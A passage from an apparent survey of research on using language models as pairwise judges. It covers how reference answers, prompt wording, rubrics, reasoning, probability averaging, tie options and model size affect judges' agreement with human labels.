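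Not all such instructions help much, however. RefEval-Rules adds advice to LLMBar-Ref about using the reference to understand what success looks like and checking which candidate is similarly effective, but is otherwise almost the same prompt, and it scored only 1.2 points higher. The two prompts that did much better, RefEval and RefMatch, direct the judge to look for closeness to the reference and to penalise extra content. These prompts differ in other ways too, but the judges seem to have gained most from being told to reward resemblance, even though this should risk marking down good answers that differ from the reference.

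The choice of datasets helps explain this. In the adversarial pairs, one response doesn't follow the instruction, and a reference that does makes the failure easier to see. Adding a reference gained between 4.6 and 8.3 points with each family of prompts. MT-Bench is closer to ordinary conversation, and adding a reference there made no difference with the LLMBar and HREF prompts. RefEval beat Ref-Free on MT-Bench by 5.8 points, but mainly because Ref-Free did so badly. The best prompt without a reference scored 76.5%, almost the same as RefEval's 76.7%. The Ref-Free prompt includes an instruction to prefer brief responses without explanations, which doesn't suit many conversations, and the judge may have used the reference to gauge how long a good response should be.

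The researchers also excluded three HREF categories. They left out brainstorming and open questions partly because these are more subjective, and summarisation to avoid overlap with InstruSum. In the original HREF study, a reference hurt Llama 3.1 70B in four categories, including these three, and helped it in all five that the researchers kept. From InstruSum they kept only pairs on which every annotator agreed. These are sensible ways to get clean labels, but they favour tasks on which good answers look alike, so we should not expect the 79.1% to hold for brainstorming or creative writing.

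Judges also need the most help with creative writing. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models working as zero-shot pairwise judges of subjective writing averaged 53.9% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The test did not include reference answers.

### Which judges gain?

The next table gives each judge's accuracy over the five datasets.

| Judge | LLMBar-Base | Ref-Free | RefEval | RefEval minus Ref-Free |
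|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.3% | 80.1% | 84.9% | +4.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 79.5% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5% | 74.5% | 77.4% | +2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% | +5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
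| Mistral Nemo | 65.6% | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |

Weaker judges gained more, as the simple model predicts. The five judges that scored below 75% with Ref-Free gained an average of 6.7 points, and the five above 80% gained 2.1. Gemma 2 9B with a reference did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B.

Shi and colleagues write in an appendix that RefEval significantly improved every judge, but in their own results Llama 3.1 70B's gain over Ref-Free was not significant, and Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly worse. They also highlight Llama 3 8B's gain of 17.4 points over LLMBar-Base, but 12.2 of those points came from switching to Ref-Free, which gives the judge no reference. The average benefit is 4.2 points when calculated from the individual results and 5.4 when calculated from the dataset averages, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

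Using references it had written itself, GPT-4o scored 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch, compared with 86.8% without references (Ref-Free). A strong judge apparently does better when it evaluates the answers itself than when it picks the one most similar to the reference. The best current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so references written by a model of similar ability probably help them little on tasks like these.

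### Do better or additional references help?

A co-author of the paper revised GPT-4o's references for 23 of the 319 adversarial pairs to test whether better references could help strong judges. The co-author saw only the instruction, not the candidates or the human verdict. On the full adversarial set, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each gained about 2 points.

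This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers picked the 23 pairs from those GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its score on them could hardly fall. A rise of 1.6 points on 319 pairs is about five pairs, so GPT-4o still got most of the 23 wrong with an expert's reference. To estimate the typical benefit, the researchers would have needed to revise references for a random sample of pairs.

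References from a weak model helped Qwen 2.5 7B almost as much as references from a strong one. It scored 71.0% with no reference, 73.1% with references from Tulu 2 7B, a small older model, and 73.5% with references from GPT-4o. These figures leave out HREF. On questions with one correct answer, however, a wrong reference was far worse than none. For an open-ended task, a mediocre answer may still show the judge what kind of response the user wanted.

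Supplying several references, to represent more than one good answer, helped surprisingly little. Shi and colleagues had each judge compare the candidates once per reference, with references from different models, and took a majority vote. Average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Putting three references into one prompt and asking for overall similarity did worse than RefEval with a single reference, 76.2% against 78.2% on four datasets. The three-reference prompt did better on MT-Bench, where several references ought to help most, but the difference of 1.4 points (78.1% against 76.7%) on 200 pairs could easily be chance.

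References also raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. The judges may have agreed more because they were right more often, or only because they shared the reference's bias. If their errors were independent, the improvement in accuracy alone would have raised agreement by nearly 6 points, so the 4.8-point increase isn't evidence of shared bias.

Training provides better evidence that the judges did more than measure resemblance to the reference. Shi and colleagues had a version of Llama 3 8B write five answers to each of 60,000 instructions, chose the best and worst with various methods, and trained the model to prefer the best. They then tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers. Choosing answers by word overlap with a reference gave a score of 56.4, and choosing by similarity in meaning gave 58.8. Using Llama as its own pairwise judge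 gave 67.5 without the reference and 73.1 with it. The reference helped a lot on coding and maths, but for a second model, based on Qwen 2.5 7B, it helped less on creative tasks.

### When a reference spoils the evidence

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, got a much worse result with references. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked pointwise, checking 310 news summaries for errors one at a time. Human annotators had labelled 632 sentences from the summaries as correct or erroneous. The researchers varied whether the judge also saw the original article, a human-written reference summary, or both.

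| Shown with the summary | Erroneous sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

When given the article, the judge stopped flagging most of the correct sentences as errors. Adding the reference made it flag most of those sentences again, and two repeat runs gave nearly the same result. The likely reason is that a news summary leaves out most of the article. If a candidate includes a detail that the article supports but the reference omits, the judge finds no support for it in the reference and marks it as an error. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because checking against another short summary is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this.

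Unlike the substituted references in Lee and colleagues' study, these summaries were correct, so the judge had little reason to disregard them.

On single-answer questions, placing a reference beside the source text raised the same judge's balanced accuracy by 0.05. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. That rule is too simple for pairwise judging, because RefEval beat Ref-Free by 3.5 points on InstruSum, which also consists of summaries with their source documents. With the LLMBar and HREF prompts, the reference made almost no difference on InstruSum, but it did no harm.

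False alarms that affect both candidates equally still don't cancel out in pairwise judging if the judge reduces each candidate to "error" or "no error". If a pair has one correct and one erroneous sentence, and the judge flags them independently and guesses when it flags both or neither, its pairwise accuracy equals its balanced accuracy. The reference would therefore still lower it from 77% to 62%. A pairwise judge can do better only by weighing how serious each flagged problem is, for example by treating an invented quotation as worse than a detail that isn't in the reference.

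A difference in what people were judging probably explains more of the conflict. Kumar and colleagues used labels for factual errors, and whether a detail appears in the reference doesn't affect whether it is true. The InstruSum annotators judged each summary's overall quality and how well it followed the instruction. An accurate summary can still miss the main point, and a reference helps a judge notice that by showing what another writer thought important.

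The instructions may matter too. RefEval explicitly discourages content that the reference lacks, and penalising such content caused the false alarms in the news summaries. This instruction works when the user wants a short, precise response. A judge of news summaries should instead be told that a sentence missing from the reference may still be true and must be checked against the article. Running pairwise judges on the same summaries with both kinds of instruction, once for accuracy and once for overall quality, would show how much each difference contributes.

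To check whether a reference answer is likely to help on a new open-ended task, a researcher can take a small sample of pairs that people have already ranked and count how often the preferred candidate is the one closer to the reference. If it is closer only about half the time, as in brainstorming, the judge will probably do better without the reference.

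## How much does the wording of the prompt matter?

RefEval's instructions seem to have helped its judges more than the reference answer did. Other parts of a prompt can also change a verdict, even when there is no reference. Some changes give the judge a different task, for example by naming another criterion. Others only rephrase the request and ideally would have no effect.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tried two equivalent wordings of a pairwise prompt on ten questions, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini as judges, with 20 runs per wording. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%). The wording may not explain all of these changes, because the answers were deliberately close in quality and the judges often changed their verdicts even when the prompt stayed the same. If 60% of runs favour one answer, two sets of 20 runs with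 identical wording will have different majorities about a quarter of the time.

*JudgeSense* (2026) separates the effect of wording from a judge's ordinary inconsistency by comparing how often the judge agrees with itself across different wordings and when it gets the same wording twice. Across 880 items and 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. The drop was 0.181 on a task with ordered grades and at most 0.057 on the other three.

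### What happens when the criterion changes?

Suppose someone asks why old-fashioned light bulbs have tungsten filaments, and a judge compares two answers:

- Answer A: "Tungsten is a metal that suits the purpose."
- Answer B: "Tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal, about 2,400°C, so it can glow white-hot without melting."

Answer A is true but explains nothing. Answer B explains the choice of metal but gets the melting point wrong by about 1,000 degrees. Say the judge would give A 10 for correctness and 2 for usefulness, and B 6 and 9. If it puts a weight w on usefulness and 1 − w on correctness, B wins when

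9w + 6(1 − w) > 2w + 10(1 − w)

which means w > 4/11, or about 0.36. A prompt that asks which answer is more correct sets w close to 0, and A wins. A prompt that asks which is more helpful sets it much higher, and B wins. The default MT-Bench prompt lists several qualities without weights, so each model has to supply its own, and two models could reasonably disagree.

More detailed criteria still leave room for interpretation. In one of their prompts, Ba and colleagues tell the judge to reject a response for any "material" error. The judge then has to decide whether an error of 1,000 degrees is material when the user only wanted to know why the metal is tungsten.

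If one answer is both more correct and more useful, the weight a prompt gives to each quality makes no difference. The weighting can change the verdict only when one answer is more correct and the other is more useful, so a test made of ordinary pairs may show little difference between prompts.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar to test judges on such conflicts. In the 319 adversarial pairs, out of 419, the response that doesn't follow the instruction tends to have a better tone, more detail or neater formatting. One instruction asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better response says in one sentence that there was an independence referendum. The other is a paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, economy and politics that never mentions the vote. Experts who had not built the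 dataset agreed with each other on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs, so the labels are much less subjective than MT-Bench's.

In the plain prompt, Zeng and colleagues asked the judge only which response is better. They then added rules. Under these rules, the judge should first consider whether a response precisely carries out the instruction, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and detail. A response should contain no more and no less than the user asked for, and the order of the responses shouldn't matter. The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs, averaged over four subsets.

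| Prompt | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | LLaMA 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1% | 60.7% | 32.6% | 32.0% |
| Rules | 80.8% | 65.2% | 37.1% | 30.6% |
| Rules and brief reasoning | 76.6% | 55.1% | 39.0% | 33.2% |
| Rules and the judge's own questions | 82.0% | 66.1% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Rules and the judge's own reference | 82.6% | 66.3% | 41.5% | 31.7% |
| Rules, questions and reference | 82.8% | 69.5% | 43.4% | 38.9% |

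The "own questions" are a short checklist that the judge generates for each instruction. For a request for three health tips, GPT-4's checklist covered whether the response gave exactly three tips, whether they were relevant and whether it included nothing else. Adding a checklist helped GPT-4 only slightly when it already had the rules.

The rules improved GPT-4's accuracy by 7.7 points. This seems to be mainly because they describe the standard behind the labels. That is a good reason to write down the criterion, but these rules don't suit every task. The rule against extra detail, for example, is wrong for readers who like it. On LLMBar's 100 natural pairs, which are closer to ordinary use, the rules raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 93.5% to 95.5%. Zeng and colleagues also found that different prompts performed similarly on MT-Bench and two other sets of human preferences.

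ChatGPT's scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because of how the researchers selected the adversarial pairs. They ran four ChatGPT-based pairwise judges on each candidate pair in both orders and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct.

### Do rubrics, examples and reasoning help?

A rubric describes what the judge should reward and penalise, and worked examples illustrate that standard. Reasoning lets the judge work through the comparison before it chooses.

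Jayarao and colleagues compared these additions on RewardBench, using three small Qwen 3 models (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B) as pairwise judges. Each model judged every pair of responses in both orders. The table gives the 4B model's accuracy on the benchmark's four categories and its average computation relative to the plain prompt. "Thinking" is a built-in mode in which the model reasons at length before answering.

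| Addition | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Three examples | 92.0% | 65.5% | 90.6% | 80.7% | 3.7 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| Three runs combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
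| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, more than twice the gain from seven examples, and used less than a quarter of the computation. However, thinking is slow for the amount of computation it uses, because a model has to produce its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Subramanian's tests, a similar model took about two minutes per verdict when it reasoned.

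In the safety category, the rubric did better than thinking. Whether a model should refuse a request is a matter of policy, and a judge can't deduce someone else's policy by thinking harder. The researchers' safety rubrics supply that policy by defining a correct refusal and warning against refusing harmless requests. A rubric did almost nothing for the reasoning category, because knowing that a proof should be valid doesn't help a judge find the mistake in one. A judge that has to apply a policy to a complicated case probably needs both a rubric and thinking.

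Examples seem to have worked much like a rubric, with their largest gains in Chat Hard and Safety, but using seven of them required over six times as much computation. On LLMBar, one or two examples made no significant difference to judges that already had the rules. The weakest judge, the 0.6B model, benefited less evenly. Thinking raised its accuracy on Reasoning from 51.5% to 70.3%. On Safety, seven examples raised its accuracy from 47.8% to 58.0%, but it scored only 44.0% with the rubric and 48.1% with thinking. No addition got it above 50% on Chat Hard.

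Thinking helped Qwen 3, but in the LLMBar results, reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 4.2 points and PaLM 2's by 10.1. Training is a likelier explanation for this difference than the kind of pair, because most of RewardBench's Chat Hard category comes from LLMBar. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were only told to explain themselves briefly, and Zeng and colleagues noticed that the explanations often favoured the response that was better on the surface. Qwen 3's thinking mode was trained on long reasoning, which gives the model more opportunity to correct an initial mistake. Results from 2023 on "step-by-step" prompts therefore don't reliably predict how current reasoning models will perform.

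### Should the verdict come from text or from probabilities?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. A program that reads only the judge's text can record which option the judge chose, but not how close the two options' probabilities were.

Suppose a judge gives the light bulb hint for tungsten a 90% probability of being better in one order and 40% in the other. If the program reads only the written verdicts, they contradict each other and the pair becomes a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives 65%, so the light bulb hint wins. Averaging also works for scores. Suppose a judge is 60% likely to give each of two texts a 7, and 40% likely to give the first an 8 and the second a 5. Both get a 7 if the program takes the most likely score, but their averages are 7.4 and 6.2.

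Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this with four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). Averaging was more accurate than taking the most likely option in 92 of 120 comparisons. The next table shows RewardBench accuracy for the three judges without special training for judging. Each one chose between two responses, scored both in one prompt, or scored each alone, on a scale from 1 to 9. "Reasoning" means the prompt asked for a brief explanation first.

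| Judge and task | Likeliest, reasoning | Likeliest, no reasoning | Average, reasoning | Average, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choose | 88.4% | 89.7% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o, score both | 86.7% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o, score alone | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choose | 68.9% | 58.9% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, score both | 71.7% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
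| Llama 3.1 8B, score alone | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B, choose | 56.3% | 53.8% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Mistral 7B, score both | 67.3% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Mistral 7B, score alone | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |

Averaging helps mainly by breaking ties. When Llama scored responses alone without reasoning, its likeliest scores were equal on 35% of pairs, and the averages picked the better response in 69% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties should add 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.5), or about 6.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 7.1 points. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3.7 points, and the actual gain was 4.0.

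Reasoning reduces the benefit of averaging, because a model that has just argued for one response is nearly certain to choose it. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, leaving almost no variation to average over. Brief reasoning still helped the two small models when they had to choose a response.

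The output format also mattered for small judges. When Llama gave no explanation, asking it for two scores instead of a choice raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 76.8% with averaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing the scores acts as an intermediate step. GPT-4o did better when asked for a choice instead of scores.

When a provider doesn't reveal these probabilities, a researcher can run the same prompt repeatedly and count the verdicts. In Yagubyan's main experiment, a single verdict differed from the majority of 50 runs 13.6% of the time on average. The majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. Repeating the prompt takes many extra calls and only measures the model's preference more precisely. That preference may still be wrong.

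### Is it useful to allow ties?

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of possible verdicts. With reasoning and averaged probabilities, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.2% on RewardBench when it had to choose a winner, 73.2% when it could also choose a tie, and 70.0% when it could also rate one response as much better. The order was the same on MT-Bench.

The test favoured a forced choice to some extent, because every RewardBench pair has a winner and the researchers kept only the MT-Bench pairs on which people were unanimous. Calling a tie could therefore never earn full credit. Judges also seldom call a tie when they should, which is a better reason to doubt the tie option. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight models compare responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. The judges were allowed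 to call a tie but did so on only 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs. When they scored the responses separately, they gave 85% to 93% of pairs identical scores.

Separate scores may not always be better at recognising equal quality, because a judge that gives every answer a 6 would tie every pair, whether or not the answers were equally good. Yagubyan's judges scored the competing answers an average of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which might mean that the answers were equally good or that the scores were too close to the maximum to show a difference.

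If ties matter, a researcher can make the model choose one response and treat probabilities near 50% as ties. The researcher should set the cut-off using pairs that people have judged, because one model's 60% may be as uncertain as another's 90%.

### Is it better to compare two candidates or score each alone?

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, argue that putting two responses side by side makes a judge focus on surface differences. In one LLMBar test case, the user asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One response describes a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other lists about a dozen applications. When GPT-3.5 compared them, it chose the list for its breadth. When it first assessed each response separately, it detected that the user had asked for only one example.

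The researchers proposed a hybrid, PrePair, in which the judge assesses each response alone and then compares the two responses using both assessments. The table gives accuracy for all three methods on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, and for the first two on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs.

| Judge | Adversarial, alone | Adversarial, compared | Adversarial, PrePair | Chat, alone | Chat, compared |
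|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Comparison did worse on the adversarial pairs and better on the ordinary ones. Both gaps were largest for GPT-3.5 and smallest for GPT-4o, whose 1.9-point difference on the adversarial pairs could be due to chance.

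Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations for wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the fault in the response it chose but gave it too little weight, as a judge of the light bulb answers might point out the wrong melting point and still prefer B. This supports the idea that comparing responses changes how much weight the judge gives to their different qualities, though proving it would require showing that such cases are less common when responses are scored separately.

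The way Zeng and colleagues selected the adversarial pairs weakens the argument. They kept pairs that ChatGPT got wrong when it compared the responses, so GPT-3.5 would look worse at comparing than at scoring on these pairs even if the two methods were equally reliable overall. For GPT-4, they found no significant difference between comparing and scoring.

Tripathi and colleagues provide evidence without this problem. They recorded which of two MT-Bench responses a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style, and asked the judge again. The rewritten response then won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two directly, but only 9% when it scored each one alone. No people compared the rewrites with the originals, so some may really have been better, but that wouldn't explain why the same rewrites had so much less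 effect on separate scores. However, a judge that is less likely to reward an irrelevant change may also be less likely to reward a small real improvement, which would explain why direct comparison does better on ordinary pairs.

Wang and colleagues recommend that strong judges such as GPT-4o compare the two responses directly and that small judges score each response alone. In both cases, they recommend using averaged probabilities and no reasoning. GPT-4o reached 90.5% by comparing and 88.0% by scoring, while Llama 3.1 8B reached 74.2% at best by comparing and 79.3% by scoring.

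The best method may also depend on the criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) used 100 pairs of Romanian texts for each of three criteria, based on questions about public administration documents. Gemini wrote the texts, and two native speakers chose the better one in each pair. For the relevance of an answer to the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the speakers on 90% of pairs when it compared the answers and 83% when it scored them separately. For faithfulness to the source document, the figures were 85% and 86%, but splitting each answer into claims and checking each one raised agreement to 96%.

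Comparing answers has a less certain advantage for judging relevance than checking claims has for judging faithfulness. The advantage for relevance is seven pairs, and in Romanian, Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse when it compared the answers (80%) than when it scored them (83%). On a similar English dataset, all three judges did better with comparison. Splitting an answer into claims gave the highest agreement on faithfulness for every judge in both languages, presumably because a single false claim is easy to miss in a long answer.

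On the third criterion, the relevance of the retrieved document, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 90% of English pairs but only 8% of Romanian ones. Each pair contained the original pages and the same pages with an unrelated one added. Random guessing would agree with people about half the time, so 8% suggests that either the program misread the model's verdicts or the model applied a different standard. For instance, it may have counted a document as relevant if it contained the answer, which both versions did, and then chosen the longer one. Reading a few dozen verdicts would probably have revealed the problem, and a clearer criterion might have fixed it.

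### Does a good prompt work for every judge?

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine prompting strategies with four open-weight judges in 27 languages. The strategies included worked examples, reasoning, giving the judge a role such as expert translator, and writing the instructions in the language of the text being judged. The judges rated translations, summaries, answers and maths solutions one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, producing about 1.07 million scores. Most of these texts were human-written references, so differences between scores should come mainly from the judge and the prompt.

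The researchers measured how much of the variation each factor explained:

η² = variation associated with the factor / total variation

The choice of judge explained 8.7% and the choice of strategy 1.2%. The interaction between them explained another 5.6%, meaning that a strategy's effect differed from judge to judge. Instructions in the candidate's language raised Gemma 3 27B's average score by 0.83, but lowered Aya Expanse 32B's by 0.32 and the two Qwen judges' by 0.20 and 0.10. The average effect across the four judges is about +0.05, which on its own would make the language of the instructions seem hardly to matter.

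Part of the interaction may come from Gemma's unusually low scores under plain English instructions. It gave the reference answers to questions an average of 2.29, far below the other judges, and nearly any change to the prompt brought its scores close to theirs. Its gain of 0.83 may therefore reflect that low starting point. A shift that affects every text's score equally wouldn't change a pairwise verdict anyway.

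Agreement with human scores is more relevant to pairwise judging because it depends on how the judge orders the texts. On 12,565 translations involving African languages, Gemma's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.46 with instructions in the candidate's language and 0.41 with instructions in English. Aya did better with English instructions, at 0.33 compared with 0.22. Both judges scored the same translations, so the opposite effects must come from the judges or from how they handled the translated prompts. Native speakers had checked only some of those prompts. Prompts that gave the judge a role had the highest average correlation across three datasets, but they were not the best for Gemma on these translations.

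In pairwise comparisons, the effect of a prompt also depends on the judge model. Brief reasoning made GPT-4o slightly less accurate on RewardBench but helped Llama 3.1 8B when it had to pick a winner. On LLMBar, reasoning hurt PaLM 2 and slightly helped LLaMA 2. A researcher who changes the judge model should therefore test the prompt again.

The final test should use pairs that weren't used to choose the prompt. Suppose nine prompts each have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 200 pairs. The standard error is 3.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the nine will score nearly 5 points too high on average by chance. This excess is smaller when all the prompts are tested on the same pairs, but it could still be larger than many of the differences between prompts.

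## Do larger models agree more with people?

Larger judges usually agree more with people, but most of the improvement comes below about 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and the usual measure of its size). Above that, a model's generation and whether it reasons before giving a verdict often matter more than size. Most comparisons don't separate these effects, because a company's largest model may also be its newest, and a small model that reasons can solve problems that a much larger one gets wrong when it answers immediately.

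The 3.5-point gap between WikiHint's 8B and 70B judges is fairly good evidence about the effect of size, since both are Llama models of the same generation and neither reasoned before judging.

*LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) was an early test of zero-shot pairwise judging across model sizes, from 220 million to 13 billion parameters. The models compared summaries of 100 passages for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Most models with at least 3B parameters reached rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with human scores, and smaller ones did worse. But the best judge was the 3B version of FlanT5, ahead of the 11B version. The same models did much worse when they scored summaries one at a time with a simple prompt, with no correlation above 0.20.

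### What happens between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters?

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 judges on the same 11,765 pairs from 17 datasets. Of the reference labels, 66% come from human preferences, 11% from AI preferences, and 24% from benchmarks that label responses by criteria such as correctness or following instructions.

The table shows the accuracy of 18 of the judges. The "human labels" column gives the average accuracy on the nine datasets that people labelled, weighted by the number of pairs in each. JudgeBench contributes only 154 pairs, so its figures have standard errors of 2 to 4 points. "Active" parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in some designs are a small part of the total.

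| Judge | Parameters | All pairs | Human labels | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 47.9% | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 59.3% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 63.8% | 57.4% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 66.7% | 60.8% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 70.8% | 65.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 122B (10B active) | 69.0% | 62.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397B (17B active) | 69.1% | 63.1% | 85.7% |
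| Qwen3.6 | 27B | 71.6% | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 7B | 58.7% | 56.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 14B | 64.5% | 60.9% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 32B | 65.3% | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 291B | 67.2% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7T | 69.8% | 66.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B (17B active) | 66.9% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B (17B active) | 67.5% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
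| Gemma 3 | 27B | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 71.6% | 66.5% | 88.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 72.7% | 67.6% | 93.5% |

In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on all pairs rises by 23 points from 0.8B to 27B parameters, then falls by nearly 2 points at 122B and is about the same at 397B. Kimi K3 has about 100 times as many parameters as the 27B model but is only 1.9 points more accurate.

The fall after 27B is too large to be chance on this many pairs, but it is less surprising when the models are compared by active parameters. The 122B model uses only 10B of its parameters for each token, while the 27B model uses all of them. Similarly, the two Llama 4 models both use 17B, and Maverick scores only 0.6 points higher than the other with almost four times as many parameters in total. The test may also overstate Qwen3.5 27B's agreement with people a little. The researchers screened the pairs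 with that model, using judgments that stayed the same when the responses were swapped, which may have removed pairs that were difficult for it. Gemma 4 31B was not used in the screening and scored slightly higher, so the screening alone doesn't explain why judges around this size do well.

A new model generation can improve agreement with people more than a large increase in size. Gemma 4 31B scored 4.4 points higher than Gemma 3 27B on all pairs, with only slightly more parameters.

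Reasoning probably explains the oddest figure in the table, Qwen3.5 4B's score of 81.2% on JudgeBench. This is well above the score of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 100 times as many parameters but doesn't reason before it answers. In Subramanian's tests, Qwen3.5 4B came close to this score only when it could reason, so it was probably reasoning here too. But training a model to reason doesn't guarantee a high score. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models all had such training, and the largest reached only 60.4%.

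Some of the smallest models' errors may come from position bias or from failing to name a winner, rather than from poor judgment. Qwen3.5 4B scored 33.7% on pairs of summaries, where a coin toss would score 50%. The scoring counts unreadable verdicts as errors, and presumably ties too, so the model may often have failed to name a winner. The 0.8B and 2B models also have severe position bias, which could affect their scores because each judge gave its overall verdict with the responses in only one order.

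### When does the smaller model do better?

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six families. Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful post. Experts had scored human-written replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability (whether someone could post the reply without editing it). The researchers turned these scores into preferences, treating equal scores as ties. Every judge returned only a label, so differences in reasoning before the verdict cannot explain the results.

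The next table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts on coherence, for pairs of replies to the same post. The judges had a zero-shot prompt. The last two columns count how often the larger model had the higher kappa across 12 combinations of prompt and quality.

| Family | Sizes | Kappa, smaller | Kappa, larger | Larger ahead, same post | Larger ahead, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
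| Qwen 2.5 | 7B, 72B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 12 | 10 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 32B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 10 | 12 |
| Mixtral | 47B, 141B | 0.21 | 0.23 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama | 8B, 70B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 8 | 9 |
| Command R | 7B, 104B | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5 | 8 |
| Mistral | 7B, 22B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 2 | 9 |

The larger model was ahead in 46 of 72 comparisons on replies to the same post, and in 59 of 72 on replies to different posts. Mistral and Command R were the exceptions on replies to the same post. Mistral 22B's kappa was close to zero on every quality, and it gave every reply a 1 when scoring them separately. It seems to have failed at the task, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of size. In the Command R family, the smaller model was released in December 2024, four months after the version of the larger model tested. Improvements in the newer model may have offset its smaller size, though a split of five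 to seven is too close to be good evidence of a difference either way.

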